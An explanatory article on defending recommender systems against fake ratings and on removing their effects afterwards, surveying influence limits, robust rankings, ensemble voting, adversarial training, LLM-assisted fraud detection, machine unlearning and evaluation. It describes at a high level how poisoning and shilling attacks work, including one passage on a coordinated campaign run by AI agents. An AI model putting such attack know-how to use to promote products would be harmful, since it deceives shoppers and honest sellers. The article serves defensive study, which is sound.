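*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) proposes that an account should have little influence until its ratings have proved useful. Its "influence limiter" keeps a separate balance for each pair of rater and shopper. Suppose Finn is a rater and Ana is a shopper. When Finn rates a product, the system records how much his rating changed its prediction of Ana's rating. If Ana later rates the same product, Finn's balance rises if he moved the prediction towards her rating and falls if he moved it away. The harm his next rating can do is limited to his balance plus a small starting allowance.

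In a simplified example, Finn's allowance lets him move Ana's prediction by 0.01 stars. He rates a phone case honestly, the prediction improves by 0.01, and his allowance doubles to 0.02. After seven ratings that each help as much as possible, he can move a prediction by 1.28 stars. He then uses his full allowance to promote the charger, which Ana buys and hates. His first seven ratings improved her predictions by a total of 1.27 stars, and the eighth made one worse by 1.28. The net damage is 0.01 stars, the same as his starting allowance.

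The operator chooses how many fake accounts to withstand and how much total damage to tolerate, then divides the damage equally among the accounts to get each one's allowance. Resnick and Sami proved that the fake accounts together can't exceed that total, whatever the share of honest raters. But the limit applies to net damage, not to the damage to any single item. The charger's seller can have fake accounts help Ana choose a phone case first, then use the influence they gain to promote the charger. Refunded buyers with long, honest histories already have influence they can use the same way.

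This protection also limits honest newcomers. An expert on chargers who opens a new account gets the same tiny allowance as a fake, so the system largely ignores the expert's first ratings. In the simplified example, halving the allowance to withstand twice as many fakes means the system loses one more helpful rating from every newcomer. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows logarithmically with the number of fakes the system can withstand, and that any method with the same guarantee must lose a similar amount in the worst case. The system can't distinguish a well-informed newcomer from a random guesser until they have rated many products. A recommender that could withstand an unlimited number of fakes would therefore have to ignore every rater.

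In a large shop, two customers may have rated none of the same products, so neither can earn influence over the other's recommendations. Resnick and Sami leave the question of how to safely combine evidence from many shoppers to future research.

The guarantee holds even if an attacker knows the method, but it covers only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker could submit ratings that look harmless at first but distort predictions once other people's ratings arrive. Resnick and Sami take this threat seriously because recommenders often use well-known algorithms, whose future behaviour an attacker can predict.

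### Cautious rankings

*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) studies a shop that shows all its customers the same ranking of products, such as phone chargers, and learns from their clicks. Its customers look from the top down, click on the first product they want, and often leave before they reach the bottom.

Standard algorithms for this task can fail badly when even a few users are fake. Suppose a good charger and a bad one compete, and honest customers look only at the top position. A few early fake users click on the bad charger and ignore the good one, so the algorithm puts the bad one first. Honest customers then never see the good charger, so the shop gets no evidence to correct the ranking. Golrezaei and colleagues proved that the number of fakes needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of customers. For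 a million customers that square is about 190, but the actual number of fakes also depends on a constant factor that the result leaves out.

Their first remedy is for shops that can estimate the number of fake clicks. The algorithm ranks one product above another only when fake clicks could not account for the difference between them. If 10,000 people have seen a product, 500 fake clicks can change its click rate by about five percentage points, so a lead of three points is not enough. After 100,000 views, the same 500 clicks can change the rate by only half a point, so a three-point lead would normally be enough.

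A shop that has no such estimate can run several copies of the algorithm in parallel, about 20 for a million customers. It assigns each customer to a copy at random, with half going to the first, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. The ninth copy gets about one customer in 512, and so about one of the 500 fakes. Later copies have cleaner data but learn slowly. When one of them determines that product A is better than product B, all the earlier copies use that result. The earlier copies also share some of their click data to help the slower ones learn. Golrezaei told MIT Sloan (2020) that this exchange helps the copies find the right degree of caution.

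Golrezaei and colleagues measured loss as the number of honest clicks a shop misses because its ranking is not the best one. With F fakes among T customers, the loss grows no faster than F + log T if the shop knows F, and no faster than F × log T if it doesn't. With a standard algorithm, the loss can grow in proportion to T, so the shop never recovers. The proofs make no assumption about what the fakes do, so they hold even against a seller who knows the algorithm. They also cover refunded buyers if the shop counts them among the F.

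The team ran its experiments only on synthetic data, where the parallel version did better than the version that was given the number of fakes. The proofs apply to a shared ranking, so they could help protect a category page but not Ana's personal top 20. The method also puts honest sellers of new products at a disadvantage, because a good new charger needs a larger or longer lead before it moves up.

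### Votes among models trained on random users

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that works with any recommender algorithm. It is based on the observation that a small random group of users may well contain no fake users.

1. A program draws many random subsets of users, for example 500 at a time.
2. It trains a separate recommender on each subset.
3. Each recommender picks one product (or a few) for every user in its own subset.
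4. For each user, the program counts these picks as votes and recommends the products with the most votes.

At the charger seller's poisoning ratio, the probability that a subset of 500 users contains no fakes is 0.9995^500, or about 78%, so most of the votes come from models trained without any fakes. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, the probability is 0.99^500, which is under 1%, so nearly every model is trained on at least one fake.

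Without an attack, the method would recommend N products to a user. If an attacker adds at most e fake profiles, the method guarantees that at least r of those N products stay on the user's list, whatever ratings the fakes contain. The program calculates the number r separately for each user, and it can be zero. Because the program tries only a sample of the possible subsets, there is a small chance, at most 0.1% in the main tests, that it gets r wrong for any user. The calculation also requires clean data to start from, which a shop may lack if its records already contain fakes.

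Jia and colleagues allow for a very strong attacker, who knows every honest rating, the algorithm and its parameters, and whose fake users can each rate the whole catalogue. But the method guarantees only that certain products stay on a list, and doesn't restrict which products fill the remaining places. If r is 7 for Ana's list of ten, an attacker could still fill the other three places, and the charger could be at the top. Only r = 10 would keep it out. Jia and colleagues present the method as a defence against untargeted attacks, and leave to future work a limit on how many users an attacker could reach with a promoted product.

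The voting reduces accuracy little, if at all. On a MovieLens dataset with a million ratings, the share of recommended films that users had rated fell from 27.0% to 26.3% with an item-based algorithm. The share rose from 32.4% to 36.3% with Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), which trains hidden factors so that items a user chose score higher than items they didn't. These tests used subsets of 1,000 users. At the charger seller's ratio, a subset of that size would contain no fakes 61% of the time.

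The number of users is a greater obstacle, because a model votes only for the users in its own subset. With 6,040 MovieLens users and 100,000 models, each user got about 8,300 votes. In a marketplace of a million users, the same number of models would give Ana about 50 votes, and giving her 8,300 would take more than 16 million models. Larger subsets would give her more votes per model, but a subset of 5,000 users would be free of fakes only 8% of the time. Jia and colleagues used subsets of 5,000 on a dataset with ten million ratings, but trained only 1,000 models because of the computation required.

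### Adversarial training

Adversarial training gives no guarantee but is much cheaper, because it needs only one model. Fake ratings do their damage by changing the hidden factors, so the method trains the model to work well even when something disturbs them. It minimises

L(θ) + w × L(θ + Δ)

where L is the usual training penalty, θ stands for the model's numbers, and w sets how much the second term counts. Δ is the most harmful disturbance of a limited size, meaning the one that raises the penalty most. The program finds a new Δ as the model changes, then adjusts θ to reduce both terms.

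In an earlier example, Ana's factors were 1.2 and −0.5, the charger's were 0.5 and 1.0, and her score for the charger was 0.1. Suppose a phone case that she really bought scores 0.2. Changing the charger's factors by a total distance of 0.1 in the worst direction raises its score to 0.23, above the case's. Adversarial training would widen the gap between the two scores until a change of that size could no longer reverse their order.

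The standard form of adversarial training is adversarial personalised ranking (APR), which allows the same size of disturbance for every user. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue that users with larger factors can tolerate larger disturbances. Their method, PamaCF, sets the size for each user accordingly. They prove that, for a simplified recommender with one item, adversarial training lowers the error with or without fake ratings in the data. They also test APR and PamaCF against black-box attackers.

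The table gives their results for matrix factorisation on Gowalla, a dataset of places that people visited. It shows the share of users whose top 50 recommendations included a target item. Without an attack, the share was zero.

| Attack | No defence | APR | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148% | 0.201% | 0.070% |
| Bandwagon | 0.120% | 0.184% | 0.064% |
| Huang and colleagues' | 0.201% | 0.034% | 0.021% |
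| Tang and colleagues' | 0.246% | 0.261% | 0.079% |

APR clearly reduced the success of only one of the four attacks. The other three became more successful, but the increases are within the variation between runs. On a dataset of news articles, APR also raised the success of the random attack from 0.032% to 0.083%, which is too large an increase to be explained by that variation. PamaCF reduced the success of every attack, in most cases by more than half.

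Both methods also made ordinary recommendations more accurate, whereas adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy in image recognition. With no attack, the share of users' held-out choices that appeared in their top 20 rose from 11.4% to 13.1% with APR and 13.5% with PamaCF. The improvement was larger under Tang and colleagues' attack. An operator might therefore adopt PamaCF for its accuracy alone.

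APR's results are probably uneven because it trains the model against the disturbance that most harms recommendations overall, while a promotion attack may hardly affect overall accuracy. The training therefore targets a different kind of damage from what the charger's seller causes.

### Giving suspect users less weight

A detector can run during training and gradually reduce the influence of users who keep looking suspicious, rather than making a single final judgment about who is fake. In *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024), a detector of this kind called GraphRfi defended well against random attacks, which resembled its training examples, but much less well against other attacks.

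*LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), from the same group as PamaCF, adds a language model to such a detector in an attempt to make it more general. It works with recommenders that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. LoRec prompts Llama 2 with each user's history and an instruction to assess how likely the user is to be a fraudster. A smaller network combines the result with information from the recommender and gives every user a suspicion score. Each user also has points, which determine how much their history counts in the next round of training. At regular intervals, users with above-average suspicion scores lose a point, and the other users share the lost points. A fake user whose score is above average every time loses nearly all influence, but an honest user can recover from a single high score.

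LoRec's training data included examples of bandwagon fakes, so the other three attacks test whether it can handle designs it was not trained on. Fake profiles equalled 1% of users, and the targets were very unpopular items that appeared in no user's top 50 without an attack. The table shows how many users had a target in their top 50 in two Amazon datasets.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | APR | LoRec |
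|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Random | 0.89% | 0.38% | 0.07% |
| Games | Bandwagon | 0.90% | 0.76% | 0.11% |
| Games | Huang and colleagues' | 0.46% | 0.45% | 0.10% |
| Games | Tang and colleagues' | 0.86% | 0.36% | 0.08% |
| Arts | Random | 5.65% | 5.33% | 0.58% |
| Arts | Bandwagon | 4.08% | 3.76% | 0.44% |
| Arts | Huang and colleagues' | 1.98% | 1.94% | 0.44% |

LoRec cut the success of every attack by more than three-quarters, and by more than 90% in several cases. In the Arts data, each target of the random attack reached about 400 users instead of about 4,000. The accuracy of ordinary recommendations hardly changed. In the news data, 11.29% of users had their next article in their top ten recommendations when there was no attack or defence. With LoRec, the share was 11.33% without an attack and between 11.18% and 11.29% under attack.

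These attackers did not know the recommender's design or parameters, and they did not adapt their fakes to LoRec. An attacker who knew about LoRec could include the suspicion score in the optimisation, much as RAGAN trains against its own detector. The test fakes came from programs that wrote whole profiles, so the results provide little evidence about refunded buyers like Finn.

Using an average as the threshold could also hurt honest users, because there are always some users above the average, even if none of them is fake. Most would regain the lost weight in later rounds, but someone with unusual tastes might not.

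*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still uses LoRec as its example of this approach. Newer defences mostly deal with somewhat different attacks. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) describes RETURN, a system that protects recommenders built on language models from false entries in users' histories. RETURN looks up which items usually occur together, deletes or replaces entries that don't fit, and combines several predictions into a final one. A charger would probably fit in the history of someone who really buys phone accessories. *Band Together* (2026) uses adversarial training to defend against sellers who subtly alter a product's content, such as its pictures, after the model has been trained, an attack that needs no fake ratings.

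### Newer attacks on defended models

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, tested PamaCF and other defences against more recent attacks. They also modified each attack so that its fake profiles would work on a wider range of recommenders. They took the substitute model used to compute the fake profiles, looked for a slightly altered version on which the profiles worked worst, and improved the profiles against that version instead of the fixed original.

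On MovieLens, with fakes equal to 1% of users, PamaCF reduced the hit ratio in the top ten by 3% to 19%. For one attack on BPR, it cut the hit ratio from 1.25% to 1.19%. For a modified version of that attack, it cut the ratio from 1.81% to 1.46%, which is still higher than the original attack achieved with no defence. The modified attack with PamaCF in place beat the undefended original in five of the six comparisons. The defence probably removed more of the attacks' effect than these percentages suggest, because the targets were random films, some of which would have appeared on lists anyway. Still, PamaCF was much less effective here than in its developers' own tests, even though these attackers didn't know which defence they faced.

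The settings differed, including in data, targets and list length, so the newer attacks may not be the only reason. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) argue in *RecAD* that researchers in this field prepare data and set up attacks differently and often don't publish their code, which makes comparisons unfair. They built a shared software library to address this.

Attackers may also adapt during a campaign. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* describes a central AI agent that directs other agents, which switch roles as they promote an item. With the same number of fake profiles, the system promoted items better than earlier attacks and made several detectors less effective. LoRec and PamaCF were tested against fixed sets of fake profiles, so their results don't show how well they would resist a campaign that changes in response to them. An operator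 could test this on a private copy of its recommender, with the defence switched on and the attacking program able to learn from the results.

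## Removing the effect after fake ratings are found

A shop that has identified all 500 fake profiles can delete them in minutes, and the charger's displayed average falls from 4.14 back to 2.0. But the recommender may keep promoting the charger, because its model was trained on the fake ratings and some shoppers have already bought the charger on its recommendation. Those orders are genuine, so a fraud check should leave them in the data.

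### What the model keeps

Deleting fake ratings works immediately only if the recommender calculates each prediction from the stored ratings. In the nearest-neighbour example, deleting the two fake profiles puts honest buyers back among Ana's neighbours, and her predicted rating drops from 4.02 back to 1.69. A model with hidden factors predicts from numbers learned in its last training run, so deletion has no effect until an update changes those numbers.

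Many shops start each update from the previous model, so the correction can be slow. Suppose the model predicts 4.14 stars for the charger, the remaining ratings support 2.0, and each daily update closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The prediction is still 3.0 after a week and reaches 2.1 after a month. The correction could take far longer if the updates use mostly new data and hardly anybody still rates the charger, because little in the new data contradicts what the model learned.

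Further training may not correct the model at all. In *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation*, Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues (2026) added a 1% bandwagon attack to three Amazon datasets and measured how often the promoted product appeared in a top ten. They compared each repaired model's figure with that of a model retrained from scratch without the fakes. In the toys data, plain fine-tuning, which continues training without any step to remove the fakes' influence, widened the poisoned model's gap from 0.22 to 0.82 percentage points. In the beauty data, it narrowed the gap only from 0.90 to 0.77 points.

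### Real purchases that fake ones caused

In an earlier example, 10,000 shoppers saw the charger in their recommendations, and the 200 who bought it gave it two stars on average. The table shows what happens to the charger during the attack and the clean-up. The purchase score comes from the simplest form of WRMF, the model for purchase data, with the same weights as before.

| Stage | Recorded buyers | Purchase score | Average rating |
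|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 200 | 0.004 | 2.00 |
| 500 fake buyers added | 700 | 0.014 | 4.14 |
| 200 deceived shoppers buy | 900 | 0.018 | 3.67 |
| Fakes deleted, model retrained | 400 | 0.008 | 2.00 |

In this example, the shop finds every fake and retrains the model from scratch. This fully removes the effect if the model is trained on ratings, because the deceived buyers disliked the charger and rated it low. But a model trained on purchases still gives the charger twice its original score.

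The extra score can lead to more purchases, which then enter the training data. If every 100 extra purchases in one training period cause 40 in the next, an initial 200 are followed by 80, then 32, and the effect dies out after about 330 in total. If every 100 cause 100 or more, it doesn't die out. These ratios are invented, and the real ratio depends on the model and on how closely shoppers follow its recommendations.

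Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated this cycle without any fraud in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. Starting from the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people, they simulated two years of purchases and retrained each recommender every month on the latest four months of data, including purchases prompted by its own recommendations. With most of the models, purchases became more concentrated on a few items as people followed recommendations more often. When people bought only what the system recommended, one model ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items. Another model, NeuMF, spread purchases about as evenly as before.

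A four-month window would eventually drop the charger's fake orders even if nobody detected them. But the purchases those orders caused are more recent, so they would remain in the data after the fake orders were gone and could lead to more purchases before they expired too.

New products are probably at greatest risk. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) describes a simulation in which people chose what to rate partly by the displayed averages. In the simulation, a malicious reviewer did the most damage where there were few honest reviews.

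### The spillover study

In *The Spillover Effect of Fraudulent Reviews on Product Recommendations* (*Management Science*), Adamopoulos (2024) found that fraudulent reviews kept distorting recommendations "even long after successfully detecting and removing all fraud incidents". Removing the reviews might be enough in the long run without a recommender, but it was not enough with one.

The article's keywords include "simulation", so the result probably depends at least partly on simulated recommendations. The result is good evidence that the effect can persist after perfect detection, but weaker evidence of how long it persists on a real site. The abstract calls the effect long-lasting and significant but gives no duration or size.

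Adamopoulos also analysed how the effect changed over time with the cost of the fraud, the speed and accuracy of detection, and the quality of the product. The charger example suggests why speed and quality should matter. If the 200 deceived shoppers bought steadily over ten weeks, detection after two weeks would leave 40 misleading purchases in the data instead of 200. A bad product also collects low ratings and returns, which count against it in any model that uses them, while a mediocre product that nobody bothers to return might keep its advantage.

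The study proposes changing the collaborative filter to remove the bias that the reviews left behind. Adamopoulos describes this correction as simple to add to existing algorithms and reports that it reduced the spillover. Since the harm in this study remained after the reviews were gone, correcting the recommender is more promising than only improving the fraud filter.

### Retraining or going back

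Retraining from scratch on cleaned data removes everything the model learned from the deleted records. This takes a lot of computation, so Netflix does not do it daily.

A model retrained without the detected fakes would still learn from any that were missed, such as the 264 fake ratings that human review missed in the earlier example. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) tested attacks on systems that first excluded the users a detector had flagged. The detector removed a large portion of the fake users, but the attacks still promoted their target items.

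Going back to an earlier model is much faster, since the shop only has to load a saved file. A model trained before the campaign is unaffected by the fakes and the purchases they caused. But the shop has to know when the campaign began, and the saved model may be old by the time the fakes are found. On Amazon, deletion came on average more than 100 days after a campaign started, according to UCLA Anderson Review. A model that old doesn't cover products launched since, or what existing customers have bought since. The next update would also train it on the deceived shoppers' purchases, and on the fakes if they were still in the training data. An old model is therefore most useful as a stopgap while the shop trains a clean one.

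### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen records from a trained model without full retraining. One family of methods splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. To remove a record's influence, the shop retrains only the model whose shard contained it. This suits a single customer who wants their data removed, but not a campaign, whose fake ratings would be spread across many shards. With ten shards, each would hold about 50 of the 500 fakes, so the shop would have to retrain all ten models. Even with 1,000 shards, around 390 would contain at least one fake.

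Other methods adjust the finished model. Ordinary training changes the model's numbers so that it predicts the recorded purchases as more likely. Unlearning changes those numbers so that it predicts the fake purchases as less likely, which researchers call gradient ascent. Some further training on honest records limits the damage to the model's other predictions.

Lubitzsch and colleagues built their method, NAU, for recommenders that generate a product's code piece by piece, as a language model generates text. Similar products share parts of their codes, so making the poor charger less likely to be recommended could do the same to good chargers. NAU therefore includes a term that protects similar products. NAU took roughly a thousandth of the time that retraining took. The table shows how far the promoted product's top-ten exposure was from its exposure in the retrained model, in percentage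 points.

| Dataset | Exposure in retrained model | Gap before repair | Gap after fine-tuning | Gap after NAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.072% | 0.902 | 0.767 | 0.081 |
| Sports | 0.139% | 0.168 | 0.281 | 0.138 |
| Toys | 0.073% | 0.221 | 0.823 | 0.074 |

NAU's gaps are small, but they are almost the same as the retrained model's exposure. A model that never recommended the promoted product would have gaps of exactly 0.072, 0.139 and 0.073. NAU may therefore have suppressed the products altogether instead of restoring the exposure they would have had without the attack. Suppression would penalise a cheating seller, which a shop might welcome, but the shop could do that more simply by removing the product from sale.

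The protection for similar products made a difference. In one set of tests on beauty products, a simpler unlearning method kept 97% of the retrained model's accuracy overall but only 87% on the products most like the promoted one. NAU also kept 97% overall, and it was slightly more accurate than the retrained model on the similar products. An operator who checked only overall accuracy would have missed that the simpler method made recommendations worse for honest sellers of similar products.

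Unlearning can also fail without reducing accuracy. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning methods on an image classifier that attackers had trained to give a chosen answer whenever a hidden trigger appeared. One method preserved normal accuracy, but the trigger could still work 35% of the time. The same method had worked better on mislabelled training images, so success against one kind of poisoning doesn't reliably predict success against another.

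### DITaR and fake orders

Unlike a wholly fake profile, the account of Finn, the refunded buyer, is mostly genuine. Deleting all its data would throw away years of honest purchases because of one charger. *Unbiased Rectification for Sequential Recommender Systems Under Fake Orders* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DITaR, a method for removing the influence of individual fake orders within genuine histories. Like LoRec, it works with recommenders that use the sequence of a customer's choices.

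The team simulated three types of fake order. Repetitive orders repeat one item several times in a row, semantic orders replace an item with an unrelated one, and sequential orders swap the positions of two items. They altered 30% of the orders of 30% of users in the milder setting, and 60% of the orders of 60% of users in the harsher one.

DITaR finds suspicious orders by comparing what an item's description suggests with what other customers' behaviour suggests, and by checking for odd popularity and breaks in the sequence. It then estimates whether forgetting each suspicious order would improve predictions on a clean set of data. If so, it uses gradient ascent to make the program forget that order, and trains the program briefly on clean data after each step.

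The table gives results for SASRec, one of the three recommenders tested. Accuracy is the share of users whose actual next choice ranked in the top ten against a random sample of other items, so it does not measure a target item's exposure. A pass is one run through the training data.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no fake orders | Accuracy, retrained | Accuracy, DITaR | Passes, retraining | Passes, DITaR |
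|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 43.3% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 140 | 5 |
| Amazon beauty | 33.6% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 175 | 5 |
| Yelp | 51.6% | 49.3% | 50.0% | 145 | 5 |

Across all three recommenders, retraining took 100 to 180 passes, so DITaR needed at least 95% fewer. The saving in time is probably smaller, because the count seems to leave out training the detector and estimating each order's effect. The comparison also omits the damaged models' accuracy before repair. It shows that DITaR's models ended up about as accurate as models trained without fake orders, but not how much accuracy they had to recover.

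DITaR beat retraining partly because each fake order in the test replaced a genuine one, which left the retrained model with less data than the original. The charger's fake orders are added to the genuine ones, so deleting 500 of them would lose the marketplace almost no useful data.

The check for harmful orders is a bigger concern in a promotion attack, because an order can improve the model's predictions and still help the seller cheat. Some of the fake orders improved accuracy, especially the swapped ones, and Qin and colleagues deliberately leave such orders alone. Finn's charger order might pass too, because people who buy phone cases often do buy chargers, and promoting one product barely changes average accuracy, as Lam and Riedl's experiments showed. To stop the charger's promotion, the check would have to measure each order's effect on the charger's exposure rather than on accuracy.

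### Records that make repair possible

A shop should hide a fake rating from shoppers and exclude it from training immediately. It should keep a copy in restricted storage until it has repaired and tested every affected model, because both NAU and DITaR need the fake records to work out what to reverse. The copy is also evidence if the seller appeals. Privacy rules may limit how long the shop can keep it, so the copy needs an expiry date.

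The shop also needs a versioned training set for each model, which is either a saved copy of the data used to train it or exact instructions for rebuilding that data. Engineers can then retrain the March 3 model on the same data without the fake ratings. If they have only today's data, any difference between the old and new models could just as easily come from three months of new customers and products.

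A record often called data lineage lists the training sets that contained each rating and the models built from those sets. Because updates usually start from the previous model, the record for a rating that entered training on March 3 may have to include every model since. The record also needs to cover saved similarity tables and the fast model that picks candidates. If engineers repair only the model that does the final ranking, the candidate model may keep sending it the charger.

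Sometimes the shop notices a strange recommendation before it knows which ratings are fake. *Delta-Influence* (2024) presents a way to trace a bad output back to the training records responsible and then unlearn them. According to the paper, leading earlier methods find only a few of the poisoned records, which leaves the effect in the model. They also flag many harmless records, which lowers accuracy. Ordinary data lineage can't identify the poisoned records by itself, but it narrows the search to those the model used.

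The shop should also log which products it recommended to each customer and which model generated the recommendation. Without that log, it can't tell which of the charger's real buyers had seen the recommendation.

### Testing the repair

Overall accuracy is a poor test of whether the effect of fake ratings has been removed. *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?* (2018) reports that removing spammers' reviews from several real datasets did not reduce the prediction error in most of them, contrary to expectation. According to *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024), researchers still lack a standard way to check that a record's influence has been completely removed from a model.

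The best available check is to compare the charger's HR@20 under the repaired model with its HR@20 under a model trained from scratch without the fake profiles. If the poisoned model put the charger on 1% of lists and the clean one puts it on 0.1%, the repaired model should also put it on about 0.1%, not zero. Two training runs on the same data can give slightly different lists, so the operator should train several clean models to see how much the figure varies by chance. The same comparison for other chargers would show whether the repair had harmed honest sellers. A shop that wants to avoid full retraining could run this test occasionally, or on a smaller copy of the system, to check that its faster method works.

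This comparison covers only what the model learned from the fake ratings. Both models also learned from the purchases of the 200 deceived shoppers, so they could agree perfectly and still recommend the charger too often. A complete test also needs a model trained without those purchases, but nobody can observe which purchases would have happened without the attack.

Counting the buyers who clicked on a recommendation doesn't show how many sales it caused. Some of them would have bought the charger anyway, while others who saw the recommendation came back a week later through the search box and aren't counted. Some shoppers would otherwise have bought a better charger, so those sales are missing from the better charger's record. *Detecting and Quantifying Malicious Activity with Simulation-based Inference* (2021) makes the same general point that, because of feedback loops, adding up the direct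 effects of known malicious users doesn't reveal what the rankings would have been without them. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* investigates whether the items affected by a loop can be identified from the data, but its method works only under stated assumptions.

A simulation can produce the missing comparison. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) ran each simulated campaign with and without the attack, using the same users, products and random seed. On music data, with a recommender that favoured popular items, the attack raised the promoted items' share of recommendations to simulated genuine users by 47 percentage points. With random recommendations, the difference was about zero. But the researchers had to specify how the simulated users would respond, and they don't claim that real people respond that way. They also didn't test what happens after the fake accounts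 are removed.

An operator gets better evidence by always withholding a small random share of recommendations, even before anyone suspects fraud. Suppose 2% of shoppers who saw the recommendation bought the charger, compared with 0.5% of similar shoppers from whom the system withheld it. Then about 150 of the 200 purchases came from the recommendation. This estimate is still imperfect, because the second group may have seen the charger in search results, where its inflated sales had raised its ranking.

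Without such an experiment, the operator can still estimate a range for the score the charger would have had without the attack. It trains one comparison model on data without the fakes, and another on data that also excludes every purchase of the charger since the campaign began. When both are versions of the simple purchase model, the charger scores 0.008 in the first and 0.004 in the second. Its score without the attack probably lies between the two, though neither version restores the sales that rival chargers lost.
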